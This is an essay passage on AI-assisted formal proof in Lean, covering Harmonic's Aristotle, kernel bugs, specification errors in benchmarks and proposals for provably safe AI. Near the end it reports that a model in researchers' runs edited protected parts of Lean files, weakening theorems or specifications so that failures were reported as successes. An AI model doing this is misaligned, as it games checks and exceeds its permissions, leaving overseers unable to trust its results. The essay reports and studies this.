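Neither success shows how often Aristotle would succeed on a typical open problem, because users publicise successes but not failures. Joseph Myers suggested on the Lean forum that somebody run an AI on an entire collection of formal conjectures and report everything, including the statements that turned out to be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* later came close to this. It tested five AI systems on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and that Bloom had selected for interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's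 GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Success on the easy problems on Bloom's site is therefore weak evidence of how AI would do on these harder ones, though the $300 limit leaves it unclear what AI can do with more computing power.

### What a reader still has to trust

Tenev's caveat named the kernel and the statement. In practice there are two more things to look at.

| What the reader trusts | What can go wrong | How to catch it |
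|---|---|---|
| The formal statement and its definitions | A valid proof establishes the wrong claim | Read them, or compare them with a vetted version |
| The kernel | A programming mistake lets a false proof through | Check the proof with other kernels |
| The axioms | The author adds an axiom that assumes too much | Print the axioms behind the theorem |
| Lean's compiler, if the proof uses `native_decide` | A compiled calculation gives a wrong answer | Print the axioms, then replace the command |

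Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates most of these with seven tiny files that all build without errors. One contains no trick, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one treats 1 as a prime number. Printing the axioms exposes two of the tricks. Another skips the kernel and fails only when somebody checks the file again. The remaining three rely on misleading definitions or types and pass every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel, so only a person who reads the definitions will notice them.

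Honest mistakes in statements are a more common worry than tricks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that most readers would accept: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is harmless because a false statement has no proof, and its author would soon find out. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove, as in Problem 124, are more worrying because Lean can then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

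A proof can also come with Lean code that proves a different statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, according to Xena, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the file proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

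### The kernel bugs of 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a purported Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel had failed to check part of a complicated kind of type definition, so it could accept a proof of a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a small example and reported it, and Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour.

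The file had also passed nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda inspected the spot that the kernel skipped, but the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed. The false proof needed both bugs to pass both checkers.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubted the value of independent checking. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compared it to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either, and said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura supplied something close to a counterexample two days later. Lean's developers and OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's historical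 point still holds, because these bugs were found in a deliberate search and nobody had believed a false theorem because of them. But they are good evidence that two checkers are safer than one, provided both are up to date.

De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that by October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. One is Breitner's verified checker, con-leche, which has been proved never to accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the verification is partly circular, and a bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. A false proof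 would now have to get past programs that rely on different compilers.

The compiler matters even more for proofs that use `native_decide`, the command that caused the dispute over Harmonic's Olympiad files. Code outside the kernel has bugs too. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in Lean's function for extracting parts of a text. The bug made Lean display a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's theorem as checked, although the kernel was not at fault.

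Scale is a less dramatic problem but may be harder to fix. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and Lean's users are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura acknowledges that the current method of checking with external kernels does not scale that far. Tenev and Achim's case depends on solving this problem, because it requires checking to take little compute even as proofs grow.

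### The Riemann hypothesis

Achim has a thought experiment, dating back to Harmonic's founding, in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis and gets back 100,000 pages. The pages are unusable without a way to check them.

Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, which would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines to a page. Before the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported file. The checkers worked on that export, which contains no runnable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could interfere with them. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) at the University of Waterloo repeated the work and published his scripts. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the results depend on and found no errors.

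This was excellent evidence for Achim's point, but it came from Claude, a general-purpose model, and not from Harmonic's technology. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI followed within days with separate Lean-verified proofs of another famous conjecture, that two classes of algebraic problems called VP and VNP differ. Writing in Lean turned out to be the part of Harmonic's approach that mattered, and other companies could adopt it.

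The Riemann hypothesis is also about the easiest case there could be for trusting a formal statement. Mathlib's version fits on one line:

```lean
∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The only unfamiliar term is `riemannZeta`. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the work behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have shaped the definition to suit the proof. They also used the theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which a badly wrong definition would probably have hindered.

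Few statements at the frontier of mathematics are like this. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, according to the Xena blog. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully, and the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

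That evidence counts against only one kind of error in the definitions. If they had left out a group that belongs on the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But the proof would still go through if they had described an entry too broadly, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

### Correctness and understanding

A correct proof of the right statement can still leave mathematicians knowing little more than that the theorem is true. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies' race to solve famous problems. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but called solving them a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

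In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that one of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later became the key to his solution of a well-known conjecture, which won him far more recognition. He argues that mathematicians reward theorems, although much of the value lies in ideas like that definition. An AI that produces theorems in bulk could therefore earn the rewards without contributing the ideas they were meant to encourage.

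Harmonic replies that people can browse a Lean proof step by step, and that leaving the checking to a computer frees them to judge what matters. This is partly right, since Lean can show which facts are available and what remains to be proved at any point in a proof, whereas a journal article often skips steps that its author finds obvious. Achim also told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody can predict which mathematics will turn out to be useful. Nineteenth-century geometry looked very abstract until Einstein needed it, and number theory now helps secure the digital economy. But physicists and cryptographers could use those theories because people understood them. A reader can inspect any one of 17 million lines and still not know which of them contain the idea.

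Lean experts share some of the worry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but alarmed by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They write that the effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery if done well, but will probably cause lasting damage if done poorly.

Both sides can cite what happened after the Riemann proof. Within two days, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the argument in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen assumptions. It proves none of these outright and relies on the Lean code for them. On November 25 a shorter version of the Lean proof appeared. It still has 76,000 lines, or about 1,500 pages, but a determined group of specialists could read it.

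## From verified software to safe AI

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a new program has no agreed formal statement to prove, so somebody first has to write down what it means for the program to work.

### What it takes to prove a program correct

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, each with code and a specification. The specification has a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. One simple example is a function that takes a list of numbers and deletes the one at position k, counting from 0. The precondition is that k is less than the length of the list. The postcondition is that the result is one number shorter, that everything before position k stays where it was, and that everything after it moves one place to the left. Given [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the function should return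 [1, 2, 4, 5].

If P is the precondition, Q the postcondition and f the code, the theorem to prove is:

```
for every input x:  if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))
```

A proof can establish that a program behaves correctly for every input, not just the ones tested. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that engineers already reason this way in their heads, following a range of inputs through each loop and condition to work out what it implies.

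The proof is only as informative as the precondition P and the postcondition Q. If the postcondition mentioned only the length, a function that returned [0, 0, 0, 0] would pass. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* describes the extreme cases, in which any program is "correct" because no input can meet the precondition or every output meets the postcondition.

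A specification can also be too strict and reject good programs. That mistake is easier to notice than a specification that is too weak, because the proof fails and somebody looks into it. A weak specification makes the proof easier, as in the easier version of Erdős's Problem 124.

### Aristotle on VERINA

Shanker (2025) announced Harmonic's result on the Lean forum on December 3, in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*. Aristotle proved that 160 of VERINA's 189 programs met their specifications and that 23 did not, leaving 6 unresolved. The 96.8% counts both proofs and refutations, and proofs alone come to about 85%.

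In Ye and colleagues' published version of *VERINA*, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 4.9%, but it had only one attempt per task. A smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, improved from 3.6% to 22.2% when it could revise its proofs up to 64 times. Harmonic has not said how much computing it used to get its own result.

One of the 23 refutations concerns a function that returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample, which Harmonic published, is the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2. The answer should contain 4 and 1, which each appear twice. According to a comment in the specification, the output should be in decreasing order of frequency, so either order is fine for these tied numbers. But the formal postcondition adds a tie-break that puts the number appearing earlier in the original list first. It therefore accepts [4, 1] and rejects [1, 4], the equally good answer that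 the code presumably returns.

Harmonic's list of highlights describes this as a bug in the algorithm, while its detailed explanation attributes it to the postcondition. The refutation shows only that the code and the specification disagree, so someone has to know what the function was meant to do to determine which is wrong.

Aristotle deserves credit for finding a mistake that careful people had missed. Students on a theorem-proving course wrote VERINA's harder tasks, at least two of the benchmark's creators reviewed each one, and every specification passed its tests. The example also shows that careful review and testing can miss mistakes.

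### How often specifications are wrong

The best evidence on this comes from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), which used AI agents to audit the 161 handwritten specifications in CLEVER, another Lean benchmark. The audit found 80 of them arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

Many of the errors were slips in Lean. In 15 problems the specification used "P and Q" where it should have used "if P, then Q". Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list if the list isn't empty. With "and", the specification also requires that the list not be empty, so no program can satisfy it for an empty list. In another 21 problems the main fault was a misreading of the task.

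The agents then tried to write programs and prove them correct against the faulty specifications. Claude succeeded on 34 of the 81 faulty entries, one of which had a faulty helper function rather than a faulty specification. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries whose fault made the specification weaker, compared with 21 of the other 64. Proof attempts were therefore least likely to expose the errors most likely to let a bad program through.

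In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues tested Aristotle itself, which proved 132 of the 183 VERINA entries they considered sound. Claude Code with an add-on for Lean proved 136, and Numina-Lean-Agent, which is also built on Claude Code, proved 159. Their provers found only 6 faulty VERINA entries, compared with Harmonic's 23 refutations. The benchmark has changed as users report errors, which may explain some of the difference. A general-purpose model with the right tools could already do this work about as well as Harmonic's specialist system.

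### The product for C and Verilog

Few companies write their software in Lean. In October 2026 Harmonic therefore extended Aristotle to C, the language of much firmware and systems code, and Verilog, a language for designing chips. Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, describes three stages:

1. A compiler that contains no AI translates the code into Lean, along with any assertions (conditions that the programmer has written into the code). If the user describes a property in English instead, AI writes the Lean theorem.
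2. Aristotle searches for a proof, and Lean checks every step.
3. Each property comes back as proved, with the assumptions it rests on; refuted, with a counterexample that the user can run; or unresolved.

Aristotle can also suggest properties after analysing the code, according to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware*.

The design is sensible. A fixed compiler can still contain mistakes, but it makes the same ones every time and engineers can test it, whereas an AI translator might misread one program in a thousand. Listing the assumptions is also more candid than calling a system "hallucination-free". Some assumptions always remain. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* notes that a proof about a program usually assumes that the operating system and hardware work, but argues that verification is still worthwhile because it gives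 far more assurance than ordinary testing.

One early use of Aristotle is at DIII-D, a fusion research facility in San Diego. In a Reuters story published by KSL, the lab says Aristotle recreated some of the reactor's control software in four hours from a 254-word prompt and a single research paper. EconoTimes gives more detail, from an abstract that General Atomics researchers wrote for an International Atomic Energy Agency workshop. Aristotle recreated C code that calculates the attachment fraction, a quantity used in managing the plasma's exhaust. It then generated a Verilog version for faster hardware and proved on the first attempt that the two agree bit for bit. In separate work, it found several rare errors in Verilog that the lab was already using in a system for measuring the plasma. The researchers estimated that finding them by hand could have taken days.

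These reports come from satisfied users, one of whom Harmonic quotes on its product page, and no outside group has repeated the work. The bit-for-bit proof is valuable because it is easy to make mistakes when translating an algorithm into hardware. But if the C code were based on a misreading of the research paper, the Verilog would reproduce the error exactly.

### Who checks a property that AI wrote?

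Harmonic illustrates its new product with Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read private data from web servers' memory. In the example, the user types "The response is never longer than the request", and AI turns the sentence into a theorem.

Heartbleed worked because an attacker could send a request with a false length, and the server would send back that much memory without checking the length. If the AI's theorem compared the response with the claimed length instead of the request's actual length, vulnerable code could satisfy it, and the server would still leak memory despite a valid proof.

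Harmonic writes on its product page that "Lean's kernel decides". The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal theorem, but it can't check whether that theorem matches what the user meant, and Harmonic names no separate check on the page for the translation from English. A self-described Harmonic employee, maxwells-daemon, was more explicit on Hacker News, writing that a Lean proof removes all doubt "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly". So in practice, users have to check the translation themselves.

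That is a lot to ask, because reading formal specifications takes considerable training, as Proofs and Intuitions notes. Programmers who write their own assertions in C partly avoid the problem, since they know the language and the fixed compiler does the translating. But they still have to think of the right assertions, and Harmonic is pitching to teams whose AI agents already write more code than the teams can review.

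AI may turn out to be better than people at writing specifications. On CLEVER, Claude judged its own first attempts valid for 147 of the 161 tasks, and Sosso and colleagues inspected those judgements. That compares well with the human authors' record. Results were weaker on *Verus-SpecGym*, which tests specifications for Rust programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of tasks, and other leading models on 51% to 58%. The models' specifications sometimes left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. Another AI, asked to judge the specifications, missed 26% of the failures that the benchmark's own evaluator caught.

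Property-based testing takes fewer resources. Software generates many inputs and looks for cases where a property gives the wrong verdict. According to Proofs and Intuitions, it exposed specifications that were too weak in about 10% of cases in leading benchmarks. On CLEVER it flagged 18 entries, far fewer than the agents' audit did. In a keynote to programming-language researchers, Kim (2026) recommended both proving a candidate property and testing it on the real system. Testing would help with Heartbleed because a good test generator would try inputs with a deliberately false length.

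### What the founders say about safety

Near the end of a February 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked Tenev and Achim whether they worried about the safety of systems like theirs. Tenev said he was "not so worried" for the moment because Aristotle's outputs were constrained. It produced Lean files and could not send requests to somebody's email account. He expected the first dangers from AI to look like cybersecurity incidents, as models ran on their own and interacted with other systems. He said Harmonic would have to take safety "much more seriously" once it connected Aristotle to the outside world. He also thought the company was probably not at the frontier of danger and could learn from other laboratories' mistakes. More broadly, he hoped people would remain in charge.

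This position is reasonable for a system that only writes proofs. It also comes with a fairly clear condition for revising it, which the October product partly meets. Aristotle now writes C and Verilog as well as Lean, and at DIII-D it wrote a version of an algorithm from a plasma control system. Aristotle does not operate the reactor, and neither EconoTimes nor KSL reports that the lab has put the new code into service. Still, code that a machine will run can affect the outside world. Tenev envisions a person deciding what to run, but Harmonic is selling the product to teams that can't keep up with their reviews.

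The new product also bears on the danger Tenev named first. A counterexample that users can run helps them fix their own faulty code, but one for another company's server would give them a starting point for an attack. KSL's story on the launch mentions that researchers had recently used AI to find critical bugs in PHP, a language used by many websites, and that the discovery set off a global rush to patch them. Harmonic's product page has a section on security, but it is about keeping customers' code inside their own systems.

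Achim's answer was more ambitious. People often use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to make sure it follows the user's intent. Achim said that by choosing Lean, Harmonic had "solved the trustworthiness question upfront". He is curious about how Aristotle does mathematics so well, but would start by giving it harder problems and studying the proofs.

This is largely right for a mathematical proof of a sound statement. "The user's intent" is harder, because the statement expresses that intent, and an AI that can change the statement can give itself an easier problem. In early runs by Sosso and colleagues, the model Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the Lean file it had no permission to touch, sometimes adding an assumption to the theorem or rewriting the specification. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes. The researchers compared each file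 with the original and restored the parts the model wasn't allowed to change, which required no interpretability. But this worked because they had an original to compare with, and a user who asks AI to write the property doesn't have one.

### Why correct outputs are not enough for safe AI

A proof establishes that a program meets its specification, and the specification can describe something harmful. Take encryption, where E scrambles a message m with a key k and D unscrambles it. A basic correctness theorem is:

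```
for every key k and message m:  D(k, E(k, m)) = m
```

A backup service needs this theorem, and the same proof works for a criminal who locks a hospital's files and promises to restore them for a ransom.

Many of the things people want from AI also have no agreed specification. Nobody has formally defined advice that is honest and kind, or a news feed that does not manipulate its readers. Achim partly concedes this when he limits Aristotle to problems where people agree on what counts as valid reasoning. Even descriptions of elementary programming tasks can be ambiguous. Besides the 80 faulty specifications in CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues found 13 tasks whose descriptions had more than one defensible reading.

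Verification is also limited when software controls a physical system. Achim mentioned users who were checking whether an autopilot controller could ever get into an unstable state. A proof checked in Lean can rule this out for the equations that describe the aircraft, but ice on the wings changes how the aircraft behaves. The proof is still correct for the original equations, but it may no longer guarantee that the real aircraft stays stable.

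Achim and Tenev do not claim to have answered these objections, and most of what they say about trust concerns mathematics and code. Other researchers have proposed something much closer to a full safety case.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only reliable way to control AI more capable than people. They start from a premise similar to Harmonic's, that checking a proof is easy, so people can accept one from an AI they do not trust. But they want proofs about the AI systems themselves and the hardware they run on, while Harmonic mostly wants proofs about what the AI produces. They also propose using interpretability to extract what a neural network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which a computer could then verify. This is nearly the opposite of Achim's shortcut.

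Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the approach more fully. A guarantee has three ingredients: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the effects that are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a probability. In simplified form, it might be:

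```
for every world model M under consideration:  Pr_M(unacceptable harm) ≤ ε
```

Here ε is a small number that people have judged acceptable. Several models are considered at once because nobody knows which one is right.

For a fusion reactor, the world model would describe how the plasma responds to the magnets, and the specification might limit the chance that the plasma damages the wall. The published proof from DIII-D shows that two pieces of code give the same answers, but it doesn't model the plasma. In Dalrymple's terms, Aristotle is a promising verifier, and somebody else has to supply the world model and the specification.

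In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can supply formal proofs of safety for the threats that matter most. A proof about the physical world covers only an approximation of it. Biology and human society are too complicated to model well enough, and even a good model would need more detailed data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. He also expects AI will not remove these obstacles until it is too late to help.

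Supporters can answer that a safety proof does not need a complete model, only a cautious one that allows for everything that might plausibly happen. David Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024) makes a narrower version of this case, arguing that useful guarantees for self-driving cars are feasible under stated assumptions. It does not claim that the method makes AI safe in general. Limiting the claim to cars seems fair for now, because engineers have spent a century learning how cars brake, and road rules give a rough specification of good behaviour. Nothing comparable exists for a new virus, or for a chatbot that talks somebody into a bad decision.

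Tegmark and Omohundro, Dalrymple and colleagues, and Dickson all argue about formal verification in general, and none of them evaluates Harmonic. Sosso and colleagues tested Aristotle, but only as a prover, which has no bearing on whether AI systems are safe.

Dickson's objection is weakest where the surroundings are themselves software. A model of a file system or a payment network can be nearly exact because people built these systems from rules. This is also where Tenev expects the first dangers. In the Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher, then at the research organisation RAND, and Byron Cook of Amazon's cloud division discussed using formal methods to secure infrastructure and, in future, to build guardrails for AI agents. A guardrail could be a small program that checks each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a file, against a written policy.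 Engineers could prove that the program never allows an action the policy forbids. The proof would hold even if the agent tried to get around the guardrail, provided that every action had to pass through it.

Somebody would still have to write a policy that forbids the right things, and research on writing such specifications has advanced much less evenly. *A Benchmark For Vericoding*, which Tegmark and others published in 2025, supplies the specifications and tests whether AI can write the code and the proofs. Most benchmarks for verified programming do the same, according to Sosso and colleagues.
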